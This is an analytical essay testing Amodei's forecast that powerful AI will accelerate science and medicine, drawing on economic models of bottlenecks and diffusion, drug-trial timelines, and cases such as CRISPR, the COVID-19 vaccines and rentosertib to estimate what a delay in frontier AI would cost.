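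That argument is weaker against powerful AI than it looks. A computer that inverts matrices does one task very well, whereas Amodei has in mind a virtual biologist that chooses the questions, designs the experiments and directs the people or robots who carry them out. In Jones's model, such an AI would take over a large share of the human tasks and so greatly accelerate research. Jones accepts this, and concludes that powerful AI would fall short of a tenfold speed-up if people still had to do more than half of their present research tasks. In mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking, AI has already solved famous open problems. Experiments make up much more of the work in drug development and particle physics.

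New tools can also create new work for people. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's observation that computers transformed important tasks in particle physics while people kept doing a high share of the important work. AI may therefore be able to do a smaller share of tomorrow's tasks than of today's.

Returns to intelligence can fall even when researchers need no laboratory. In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) model questions as points on a line, with one known answer in the middle. Routine workers extrapolate from the known answer, and beyond a certain distance their guesses are too uncertain to be worth acting on. Geniuses work out each answer afresh, and the net value of their answers falls with the square of the distance. Suppose that the value of routine work falls steadily from 1 at the known answer to zero at a distance of 0.25, and that a genius's answer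 at distance *d* is worth 1 − 2*d*². The genius then adds nothing at the known answer, 0.875 at a distance of 0.25, and only 0.5 at the end of the line, which is 0.5 away.

A manager with few geniuses should therefore assign them to questions just beyond the reach of routine workers, not to the most remote ones. As AI makes geniuses plentiful, each additional one gets a question on which it adds less. Agrawal and colleagues expect AI at first to push human geniuses towards the most remote questions, where their advantage over AI is greatest. Later, if AI becomes nearly as efficient as a human genius, they expect it to replace routine workers. Their model is theoretical, without data, and it assumes that an answer helps only with the question asked. Answers in real science accumulate and make further questions easier, so getting the first ones early is more valuable than the model implies.

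### Weak links in the whole economy

Economists often call the tasks that hold back everything else *weak links*. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), illustrates the idea with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed. He also notes that the computers on people's desks are now roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive.

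In their 2019 chapter "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth", Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI. They treated AI as the latest stage of automation, with machines taking over a growing share of tasks. As this happens, a given stock of machines has to cover more tasks, while the same number of people can concentrate on fewer, which relieves the shortage of labour in the remaining tasks. They found that bottlenecks could hold growth back for as long as people had to do some essential tasks, but that growth could explode if AI took over every task involved in producing both goods and ideas.

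Jones and Tonetti (2026) quantify the argument in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, using official figures for American private business from 1950 to 2023 and for several industries over shorter periods. No statistics record which tasks machines did in which year, so they had ChatGPT's research tool draw up long lists of essential tasks and estimate how far firms had automated each one over time, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that in every sector machines improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

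They then asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. At least 87% of productivity growth since then would have been lost, because the tasks that people still did would have held back growth. If the same is true of AI, a delay at the frontier does the most harm when the next models would take over tasks that people do now, and the least when they would only do better what AI already does. But the estimate depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the lowest possible figure for the machines' advantage in private business drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

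Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. They have no direct measurement, so they infer it from studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital, which give figures from 0.3 to 0.7. Firms can replace labour partly by automating more tasks, so the elasticity between the tasks themselves should be lower. They also note that the share of income in American private business that pays for computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have kept rising.

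Under these assumptions, making part of the economy infinitely productive can raise output surprisingly little. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, and making it infinitely productive would raise output by about 2% if the elasticity is 0.5, and by less if it is 0.3. Doing the same for all thinking work, assumed to be a third of GDP, would raise output by about 18% at an elasticity of 0.3 but more than triple it at 0.75.

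The 18% figure also leaves out any other work people might do after AI takes over their tasks. If they could all move to the remaining tasks and were just as useful there, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be about 78%. Many could not move so easily, at least not quickly, but 18% is closer to the effect of a sudden change than to what a society could achieve after adjusting.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth, assuming that automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than if growth stayed at its present rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth reaches almost 10% a year by 2040. Incomes in the model then become infinite before 2060, unless people must always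 do some essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti describe the numbers as preliminary and regard the two cases as extremes.

Some critics think even the faster case is too slow. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) says that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, and forecasts at least 30% instead, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) likewise attributes the gap between economists' and AI developers' forecasts largely to the weight economists give to weak links. The critics have a point about timing, since both simulations start from rates at which people automated tasks in the past. But a forecast of faster automation needs evidence about the tasks that are hardest to automate. If AI did 95% of all tasks with infinite productivity and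 people did the rest as before, output would rise about 3.6 times, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, and then grow only as fast as people improved at the remaining tasks.

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth can accelerate greatly only after AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links, so the large gains come later. How much harm a delay at the frontier would do still depends on whether the last weak link is a missing AI capability or something else.

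### Physical inputs

In *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, Kording, a neuroscientist, and Marinescu, a labour economist, set out to explain why their fields expect such different things from AI. Their model divides the economy into physical work, which changes the world, and intelligence, which makes those changes more useful. A smarter controller can help a car factory waste less metal, but once the factory wastes none, more intelligence produces no more cars.

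Kording and Marinescu's formal paper, *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), calls this "intelligence saturation" and gives two reasons for it. Physical inputs limit what any amount of intelligence can achieve, and adding computing power may produce less and less extra intelligence. They argue that the shortage of physical inputs should get worse because the price of a given AI task has been halving about every six months, while the US capital stock grows by about 3% a year. Robots have also become cheaper, from more than $100,000 each in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, but the decline is slowing.

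In Kording and Marinescu's simulations, wages rise for a while as AI grows and then level off, because physical inputs limit output. If people can replace physical goods and services with virtual ones, output can keep rising with AI even when physical production stands still. Whether it does depends mainly on how easily people can make that switch, which nobody has measured. Kording and Marinescu use a figure from studies of capital and labour in manufacturing, which is a different kind of substitution.

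Their other evidence is mixed. Computers and communications technology added at most about one percentage point a year to economic growth at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s, far less than the growth in computing power might have suggested. But a percentage point is a large gain in an economy that grows by two or three percent a year. In 2024 surveys they cite, American adults reported that generative AI saved them 1.4% of all working time. Today's models can do much more, and slow adoption inside firms would also produce a low figure. Their point that people with very high IQs are not proportionally more successful is weaker still, because it compares individual humans, and Amodei is asking about millions of AI copies working together.

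### AI research and superhuman AI

Some early readers of Amodei's essay objected that it seemed to assume AI would stop improving soon after it passed the best human experts. They saw no reason why the world should have only a million AIs somewhat smarter than the smartest people for the next 5 to 10 years, rather than many more that were far smarter. Such AIs could vastly expand energy production, build better computers and make robots that run experiments much faster than people can.

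Amodei anticipates part of this in a footnote, where he says he thinks powerful AI will probably help to create still more powerful AI, but with a smaller effect than people might imagine because of the "decreasing marginal returns to intelligence". He expects AI to keep getting smarter quickly, while factors other than intelligence increasingly determine the pace of science. In another footnote, he says that the progress he describes is probably near the limit of what society can absorb without extreme turbulence, so his forecast may also reflect a judgement about how fast change should happen.

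AI research is a good test of the first footnote, because most of the work happens on computers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model a loop in which better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models find better algorithms. They measure each step by its *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. They calculate the loop's strength by multiplying the elasticities of its steps and adding the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones. If the total is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even when staff and computing power stop growing.

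Suppose that algorithms that are 1% better make models 0.5% more capable, and that models that are 1% more capable find improvements 0.8% faster. The loop between models and algorithms then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the direct effect of existing algorithms adds 0.5, the total is 0.9, and the growth rate gradually falls without more staff or computing power. If the direct effect is 0.7 instead, the total is 1.1, and progress accelerates even without those additions.

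A shortage of other inputs can weaken the loop, as a shortage of laboratories does in the example of the cure. Researchers need chips to test new ideas, so a model that proposes ten times as many ideas may not produce ten times as many improvements. Cunningham and colleagues also consider shortages of human judgement and good training data. It is still unclear how severe these shortages are. Some researchers argue, for instance, that most improvements in algorithms also let developers get more out of the same data, in which case a lack of data wouldn't slow progress.

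Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would keep accelerating, even without growth in computing power, if a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the gain at roughly 9% since the launch of coding agents, although it has been rising. METR later found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. This is consistent with those estimates because computing power was still growing during the period METR measured.

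Even if AI research accelerates sharply, other fields may not speed up as much. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. AI might become much better at the narrow capabilities while improving more slowly at the broad ones.

The objection about superhuman AI is still partly right, but how strong it is depends on the other inputs. In the formula with an elasticity of 0.5, raising intelligence from 100 to a million adds less than 1% to output if nothing else changes. Anyone who expects enormous gains from superhuman AI must therefore believe that it would quickly produce more of the other inputs or find ways to do without them. That is hard to rule out, because it might put more thought into a single bottleneck than humanity has ever put into any subject. But building a solution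 takes longer than devising one. The first factory for better laboratory robots, for example, has to be built with the machines and workers that already exist.

People who think only superhuman AI could remove these bottlenecks quickly have a stronger reason than Amodei to count the full length of a pause after powerful AI arrives as a delay to its benefits, because the pause would also delay the new laboratories.

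## Medicine, from discovery to treated patient

Intelligence helps with some stages of drug development far more than with others. Researchers first look for a *target*, usually a protein whose activity contributes to a disease. Chemists design molecules that act on it, test them in cells and animals, and choose one as the candidate for human trials. Phase I trials test whether the candidate is safe in a small group of people. Phase II trials look for signs that it helps patients, and Phase III trials try to confirm this in a larger group. A regulator then reviews the results. If it approves the drug, somebody still has to pay for it and doctors have to prescribe it.

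| Stage | Rough share that succeed | What better AI could improve | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and candidate | varies widely | Choice of target, design of the molecule | Making molecules, growing cells, testing animals |
| Phase I | 50% | Avoiding toxic molecules | Watching people for side effects |
| Phase II | 30–40% | Choosing targets that matter in humans, and patients likely to respond | Waiting for the disease to respond |
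| Phase III | 60% | Finding hospitals and patients | Treating and following hundreds or thousands of people |
| Review | 90% | Preparing and checking documents | The regulator's own judgement |

Drug makers usually need 2.5 to 4 years to get from a new project to a drug candidate, according to Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that designs drugs with AI. Clinical development, the stage when drugs are tested in people, took a median of 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA (2026), which runs trials for drug makers. Even if AI designed every candidate instantly, it would remove only about a fifth to just under a third of the total time.

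Failure is also expensive. IQVIA Institute's *Global Biopharma R&D Boasts Increased Funding, Productivity and Product Launches in 2023* gives a combined success rate of 10.8% across the trial phases, the highest since 2018. At that rate, a company pays for about eight failures for every success. Estimates of the full cost of one approved drug range from about $1 billion to more than $2.5 billion, depending on how researchers account for failures and the cost of capital. OpenAI says in a paper about AI and cures that development costs double roughly every nine years.

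### The compressed century

Amodei guesses that biologists make about one major discovery a year, such as CRISPR gene editing or mRNA vaccines, and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often. That would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years, and he expects this progress to defeat most diseases.

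He is "very skeptical" that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year. Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and experiments and new equipment require a minimum amount of time and number of attempts. But he thinks most discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could work on hundreds at once. He is even open to the idea that AI could deliver 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

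On this view, the time to a cure depends less on the amount of work than on how many steps must happen in sequence and how long each one takes. Suppose a cure needs three rounds of human testing because the first two drugs fail, and researchers use what they learn from each failure to design the next drug. Patients then wait three years if each round takes a year, or thirty if each takes ten, however many other cures researchers are pursuing at the same time. Amodei assumes that a drug that works well takes about a year from start to finish, and he allows for "a few tries". If trials were much slower than that, his forecast for patients would be wrong, though his forecast for discoveries could still be right.

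### Could researchers have found CRISPR earlier?

Amodei's best-known evidence for high returns to intelligence is that biologists "could have made" major discoveries years earlier. He says people had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

In 1987, Japanese researchers found strange repeated sequences, now called CRISPR, in the DNA of the bacterium *E. coli*, but didn't know what they did. It took until 2005 for three groups to report that the stretches between the repeats often matched the DNA of viruses. Experiments on yoghurt bacteria confirmed in 2007 that the sequences were part of an immune defence. In 2012, Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and their colleagues showed that they could program one of the defence's proteins to cut DNA wherever they chose, and others used it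 to edit human cells within months.

About five years passed between the proof that CRISPR was an immune system and its use as a tool. A cleverer biologist might have noticed before 2005 that CRISPR sequences matched viral DNA, but not in 1987, when databases held very few viral genomes to compare. More intelligence could plausibly have saved several years, perhaps most of a decade, but probably not 25 years.

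Making the discovery even a few years earlier would have mattered to patients. Britain approved the first CRISPR therapy, for sickle-cell disease and a related blood disorder, in November 2023, eleven years after the 2012 paper. If that paper had appeared five years earlier and the remaining work had taken just as long, Britain would have approved the therapy in 2018.

### Slow experiments and poor data

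*Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty's reply to Amodei, argues that many bottlenecks in biology are physical rather than computational. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, which biologists do in nearly every molecular experiment, takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 per letter in 2000 to about $0.10, but has not fallen since 2020.

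The other problem is how little biologists can predict. They can't tell in advance whether *E. coli* will make a working protein from a plant gene. When scientists deleted an important gene, Akt1, in mice, about 40% of the animals died soon after birth and the rest seemed normal. More thinking about existing data won't explain why only some died if nobody has measured how they differed from the survivors.

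Laboratory robots won't quickly solve this either. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who heads the research organisation FutureHouse. His laboratory spent six months finding out that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket. A robot that followed instructions perfectly would have repeated the failure, unless it could also notice an oily film on the liquid.

The virtual biologist Amodei describes might well have suspected the gasket sooner, and he expects it to invent better ways to measure cells. McCarty agrees that AI would speed up much of this work, but notes that researchers can already make progress on it. For example, they can switch to a marine bacterium that divides every 9.4 minutes instead of every 20. They could continue this work during a pause in AI development.

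### Why strong drugs pass trials faster

Amodei blames much of the slowness of trials on weak drugs. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge trials to tell whether it is worth taking. Statistics supports him on this. A common rule of thumb for a trial that compares two groups is:

**patients per group ≈ 16/d²**

Here *d* is the drug's average benefit divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary between patients. A trial of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. If a drug works four times as well, so that *d* is 0.8 instead of 0.2, the trial needs only 25 patients per group instead of 400.

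The rule covers only the drug's benefit, not its side effects. If none of *n* patients suffers a particular side effect, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/*n*. A trial in which 50 people take the drug and none die can't rule out that it kills 6% of patients. To rule out a risk of 1 in 1,000, about 3,000 people must take it. Better AI might predict side effects, but regulators would have to see it predict many of them correctly before accepting smaller trials.

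A strong drug still takes a long time to test if the disease progresses slowly. If doctors need a year to see whether a patient's lungs have stopped getting worse, even a trial with 25 patients per group takes at least a year. Amodei concedes in a footnote that even if AI doubled the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years, people might not know it yet. He hopes for laboratory models that predict results in humans well enough to reduce the number of rounds of testing, which would help more than any increase in the number of drugs.

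### The COVID-19 vaccines

Amodei's example of a fast trial is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which he says took nine months to approve. Moderna's vaccine followed this timetable:

| Date | Event | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese researchers publish the virus's genome | 0 |
| 13 January | Moderna and US government scientists settle the design | 2 |
| 16 March | First volunteer gets a dose | 65 |
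| 27 July | Phase III begins | 198 |
| 16 November | First Phase III results | 310 |
| 18 December | US regulator authorises emergency use | 342 |

Nine months is the time from the first volunteer to the authorisation. Full US approval came in January 2022.

Design took two of the 342 days, so a better model in January 2020 could have saved at most two days there. It might have saved a few more weeks by helping to plan the trials and make the first batches. The Phase III trial mostly had to wait for volunteers to catch the disease. By the first analysis, 95 had caught it, 90 of them in the placebo group. This supports Amodei's point about large effects, because a difference that large can be detected with few cases. But the trial also had 30,000 volunteers and a widespread epidemic, and governments had paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Few other drugs have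 all these advantages.

Amodei thinks regulators arguably should have approved the vaccines in about two months. That would have saved far more time than any improvement in vaccine design, but regulators would have had to rely on early safety results or let researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Neither option required a better AI model, and many people would have refused to accept the risks.

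Intelligence mattered much more before the pandemic than during it. The vaccines relied on a chemical change to mRNA, published in 2005, and on a way of fixing the shape of the virus's spike protein, which researchers had worked out for a related virus by 2017. If the second discovery had come in 2018, the vaccine might still have arrived on the same day, but if it had come in 2021, Moderna would have had to start with a worse design or wait. Before an outbreak, nobody knows how long such a discovery can be delayed without affecting the vaccine. Once the outbreak begins, any further delay means a later or worse vaccine.

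Most people in poor countries waited much longer for a COVID-19 vaccine than the trials had taken, and the two days of design time made no difference to that wait. At the end of 2021, a year after the first authorisations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with about three in four in rich countries. A year later, the share in low-income countries was about a quarter. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply, and later many poor countries lacked the staff, cold storage or public demand to use the doses they got.

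### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is an experimental treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and kills half of patients within about two to four years of diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the decline but don't reverse it. Rentosertib's developer, Insilico Medicine, used one AI system to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and another to design the molecule. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had dosed the first patient in what it calls the first Phase III trial of a drug from generative AI.

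The company's schedule, which Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, reports, ends with approval in September 2030. Together with the dates of the earlier stages, it gives this history:

| Step | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| From target to candidate | end of 2019 to mid-2021 | 18 |
| Safety tests and preparation | mid-2021 to June 2023 | 24 |
| Phase IIa | June 2023 to August 2024 | 14 |
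| Gap before Phase III | August 2024 to September 2026 | 25 |
| Recruiting Phase III patients | September 2026 to November 2028 | 26 |
| Treating the last patients, first results | November 2028 to December 2029 | 13 |
| Application and review | December 2029 to September 2030 | 9 |

The total is 129 months, or almost eleven years, and the part that AI sped up most is 14% of it. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, told reporters that AI gets a company to a candidate quickly, but "after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic". The gap between the two trials alone lasted longer than the design stage. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reported, while the company was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong, that Insilico had decided to skip a further Phase II trial in China. Without that decision, the gap would probably have been even longer.

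The 18-month figure comes from the drug's developers, Ren and colleagues, in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (2024). *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, a 2026 review, advises caution about such figures because they come from the industry itself. The figures may also leave out earlier work. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* notes that critics faulted the timeline of an earlier AI-designed molecule for excluding the time spent developing the model.

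If Insilico's figures are right, its tools shortened a stage that usually takes 30 to 48 months to 18 months. By the formula for research that people would do anyway, getting those tools a year later would have delayed the drug candidate by about 5 to 7.5 months. The trials would have taken just as long, so patients would have waited that much longer for the drug. But if nobody else would have thought of TNIK as a target for lung scarring, patients would have waited the full year longer.

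A better model in 2019 could have sped up design and produced a stronger drug. Perfect, instant design would have saved all 18 months, but nine is a more realistic guess because chemists would still have had to make and test some molecules. The stronger drug would have saved more time. If rentosertib worked twice as well, Phase III would probably need 80 patients instead of 320, by the rule of thumb. Recruiting them at the planned rate would take six or seven months instead of 26. Together, these gains would bring approval forward by a little over two years, to about the middle of 2028. The regulator might reject such a small trial on safety grounds, which would eliminate most of that gain.

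Some of the same time could be saved without better drug design. According to the developers' paper, *AI Meets IPF*, 22 hospitals recruited 71 patients in nine months in Phase IIa. If the roughly 50 hospitals in Phase III recruited at the same rate per hospital, they would finish recruiting in about 18 months, eight months earlier than planned. The plan probably allows for hospitals that start late and patients who hesitate to risk a year on a placebo.

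Rentosertib may also fail. After 12 weeks in Phase IIa, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more than at the start, while the 17 on a placebo could breathe out an average of 20 millilitres less. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* puts the smallest change that matters to patients at about 80 millilitres. The result is promising, but the groups were small and their 95% confidence intervals overlap (11 to 186 millilitres for the drug and −116 to 76 for the placebo).

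### Do AI-discovered drugs succeed more often?

So far, AI-discovered drugs seem to do better than other drugs in Phase I and about the same in Phase II. The Boston Consulting Group studied about two dozen AI-discovered molecules and found that 80–90% passed Phase I, compared with about half of drugs historically, and about 40% passed Phase II. According to ProMarket, the group treated the Phase II rate as ordinary and called the overall effect positive but modest. The data firm PitchBook got nearly the same figures but compared the 40% with an industry average of 29%, so it saw an improvement in Phase II too. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that PitchBook had only ten completed trials. If four out of ten trials succeed, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

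*IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) describes a newer analysis that checked more carefully which programmes had used AI. It found a Phase I success rate of 75% for such programmes at small companies over the latest three years, well above that of similar companies without AI. In Phase II the two groups did about equally well. Too few drugs had gone through Phase III to compare, and success rates across the industry had not changed.

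An equal pass rate in Phase II is encouraging, because more candidates would fail there if AI only helped weak ones pass Phase I. If nothing else changes, raising the Phase I pass rate from 50% to 85% yields 1.7 times as many approved drugs from the same number of candidates.

But Phase I mainly tests whether people can tolerate a drug. Most Phase II failures are due to the drug not helping patients enough, often because it acts on the wrong target. Most of the programmes in Roland's comparison used AI to design a molecule for a known target rather than to find a new target. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how well AI can choose targets, which is the most important part of Amodei's forecast. No AI-discovered drug had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026).

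### More cures and sooner cures

A higher success rate brings patients more drugs, and brings the first good drug for a particular disease sooner, even if every trial takes as long as before. Suppose that companies begin trials of one new candidate for a disease each year, that each candidate has a 10% chance of success, and that trials always take ten years. On average, the tenth candidate is the first to succeed. If better AI raises the chance to 20%, the average drops to the fifth candidate, and patients get their treatment five years sooner.

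This also increases the loss from delay. Companies launched 79 new drugs worldwide in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Suppose AI doubled the success rate and launches eventually rose to 158 a year. If that improvement came a year late, the world would be 79 drugs behind at every later date. That is half a year's launches at the new rate, so half of the AI delay would pass through to patients. If AI raised the success rate by only a tenth, the same delay would leave the world about eight drugs behind. Only 30 of the 79 launches were the first of their kind, so the number of drugs overstates the loss to patients.

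The ten-year length of trials is only a partial objection to the case for speed, because it limits how soon the first AI-designed drugs can arrive but not how many of them work.

### Can trials get shorter?

Clinical development has recently slowed. *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) reports that its median length fell from 9.7 years in 2023 to 8.9 in 2024 and then rose to 10. Recruiting patients for a trial took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, and the gaps between trials grew by three months. Brian O'Dwyer, the IQVIA executive who wrote the article, argues that the main obstacle is now how companies carry out their trials, rather than science or access to technology. IQVIA sells help with carrying out trials, so he has an interest in this explanation, but Insilico's 25-month gap fits it well.

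A ten-year median in 2025 mostly describes drugs that entered trials around 2015, so it can't show the effect of current AI. Roland sees an effect of AI on success rates at small companies but not yet on overall speed. Companies already use AI to choose hospitals, find suitable patients and prepare the next trial before the last one ends. If existing models can do this work, a pause in frontier AI development wouldn't delay it.

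Regulators can also save time without AI. During the pandemic they let companies overlap trial phases and submit data as it came in. In 2025 the FDA introduced a voucher that aims to cut its review of selected drugs from the usual ten to twelve months to one or two. For most drugs that would save less than a tenth of the time from first human trial to approval, so reforms that speed up recruitment and shorten the gaps between trials could save more. Regulators are starting to use AI themselves, and the FDA has issued draft guidance on how companies may use it in their applications.

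Shorter trials would get every drug to patients sooner, but they wouldn't change how much of a delay in frontier AI development is passed on to patients. Reform can make up for a pause in that development only if the pause prompts a reform that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

### Patients in poor countries

Amodei argues that medicine has an unusually good record of putting its inventions to use, since doctors generally prescribe a drug once it exists. He is less confident about poor countries, where he expects poverty, corruption and weak institutions to hinder adoption. He says it would be a terrible moral failure if AI did little to help them.

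New drugs have reached patients in poor countries much more slowly than in rich ones. In 1996, doctors in rich countries began treating HIV with drug combinations that turned a fatal infection into a manageable one. The drugs at first cost more than $10,000 per patient a year. Indian manufacturers offered copies for about $350 in 2001, but at the end of 2003 only about 100,000 of the more than four million people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed treatment were getting it. With large international funding, about five million people in the region were on treatment by 2010. New drugs still reach countries unevenly, and 30 of the 79 launched in 2025 were launched only in China.

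A year's delay in discovering a drug can delay treatment even for people who would wait another seven years after its discovery to get it. The delay would make no difference to them if the money and the cheap copies were going to arrive on a fixed date, but for HIV they came because patients and doctors campaigned for drugs that already worked, and Indian companies could copy only what someone had invented. If the drugs had come a year later, the campaign would probably have started later as well.

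Health agencies can sometimes prepare before a drug exists. In April 2020, eight months before the first authorisation of an mRNA vaccine, they began setting up COVAX, a scheme to buy COVID-19 vaccines for poor countries. It delivered its first doses to Ghana in February 2021, within three months of the first vaccinations in Britain. But early on it had too little money to compete with rich countries for supplies. In spring 2021, India, where COVAX's main supplier was based, also halted most vaccine exports to deal with its own epidemic.

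## Diffusion lags

A drug needs a regulator's approval before patients can take it, but an AI developer can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people on the day of its release. Users still need time to get much out of it, and this diffusion lag has three parts. In an accounting firm, for example, the staff first have to try the model (*first adoption*). Then they have to use it for a large share of their work, not just the occasional email (*depth of use*). Finally, the firm has to change how it organises that work (*reorganisation*). It might have the model keep clients' books all year while accountants check the exceptions, instead of hiring temporary staff every spring.

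A better model helps the firm's clients only if it speeds up whichever of these parts is holding the firm back.

### Electricity in factories

In the 1980s, economists were puzzled that computers were spreading through offices while productivity grew slowly. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, pointed out in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990) that electricity had also taken decades to make factories more productive. The figures below for American factories come from the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* and Devine (1983).

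| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving factory machines |
|---|---|
| about 1884 | first use in a factory |
| 1900 | under 5% |
| 1920 | about half |
| 1929 | about 78% |

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a steel shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts carried the power from the shaft to each machine. Many owners who bought an electric motor put it where the engine had been and kept the shaft and belts, which saved little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order the work required and stop one without stopping the others. But this took new buildings, retrained workers and years of trial and error, and an owner whose old factory still worked had little reason to tear it down.

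Productivity in American manufacturing finally surged in the 1920s, and David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) links the surge to the new kind of factory. David had earlier estimated that growth in electric motors statistically accounts for about half of the acceleration.

If the first electric motor had come five years later, factories would probably have started to electrify later, because nobody could have learned to run an electric factory without one. Delaying a slightly better motor by five years in 1905 would have mattered much less, since most owners were not yet using the motors already on sale. A pause in AI development today is more like the second delay, because firms can already buy capable models. However, some later improvements, such as cheap power from large utilities, helped make the new factory layout worthwhile. If AI still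 lacks something firms need before they can reorganise, delaying the next model could do much more harm.

Like electricity, other technologies have often spread slowly. "An Exploration of Technology Diffusion" (2010), by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though newer technologies spread faster. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that the gap between rich and poor countries has narrowed in how soon they adopt a technology but widened in how much they use it. Quick adoption is therefore weak evidence that extensive use will soon follow.

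### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can make a technology look useless, or even harmful, just when firms are investing most in it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why in "The Productivity J-Curve" (2021). Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit of output a year. For two years, ten of them stop producing to redesign the firm's work around a new technology. From the third year, all 100 work in the new way and produce 15% more than before.

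| Year | Employees producing | Employees redesigning | Measured output | Output including the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 and 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 onwards | 100 | 0 | 115 | 115 |

Official statistics count a new machine as an investment but mostly leave out a new way of working. Measured productivity therefore falls by 10% in the first two years, although ten people are making something valuable. It then jumps by 28% in the third year, which overstates the improvement because part of the extra output is a return on the earlier work. On a graph, the dip and the later rise above the old level roughly form a J.

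Brynjolfsson and his colleagues applied the idea to computer hardware and software. Counting the missing investments raised their estimate of the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%. Kristina McElheran and colleagues (2025) found a similar dip in American factories that adopted industrial AI between 2017 and 2021. Productivity and profits fell at first, mostly at older firms, but earlier adopters that survived grew faster. The factories used older kinds of AI, such as machine vision, so the dip may last longer or shorter with language models.

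Weak productivity figures in 2026 are therefore poor evidence that AI will bring small benefits or that a delay at the frontier would do no harm. A firm can keep redesigning its procedures during a pause if they work with any model, and switch to the better model when it arrives, but it has to wait if the redesign depends on what the next model can do.

### Does adoption set the pace?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, however fast the models improve. In a World Bank talk with the same title, Narayanan distinguished four stages, each with its own speed limit: new methods, products built on them, early adoption by individuals, and adaptation by organisations and laws.

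*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that "deployment is not diffusion". It reports that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Use rose sharply after OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to thinking automatically. Most of these new users had needed a more convenient product rather than a more capable model.

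Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the speed of progress in methods is "not directly relevant" to AI's effects. A long lag alone would not justify this, since a fixed lag doesn't lower the pass-through. Their conclusion also requires that better models can't remove the obstacles that come after invention, which they argue is largely the case. Their example is American air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious.

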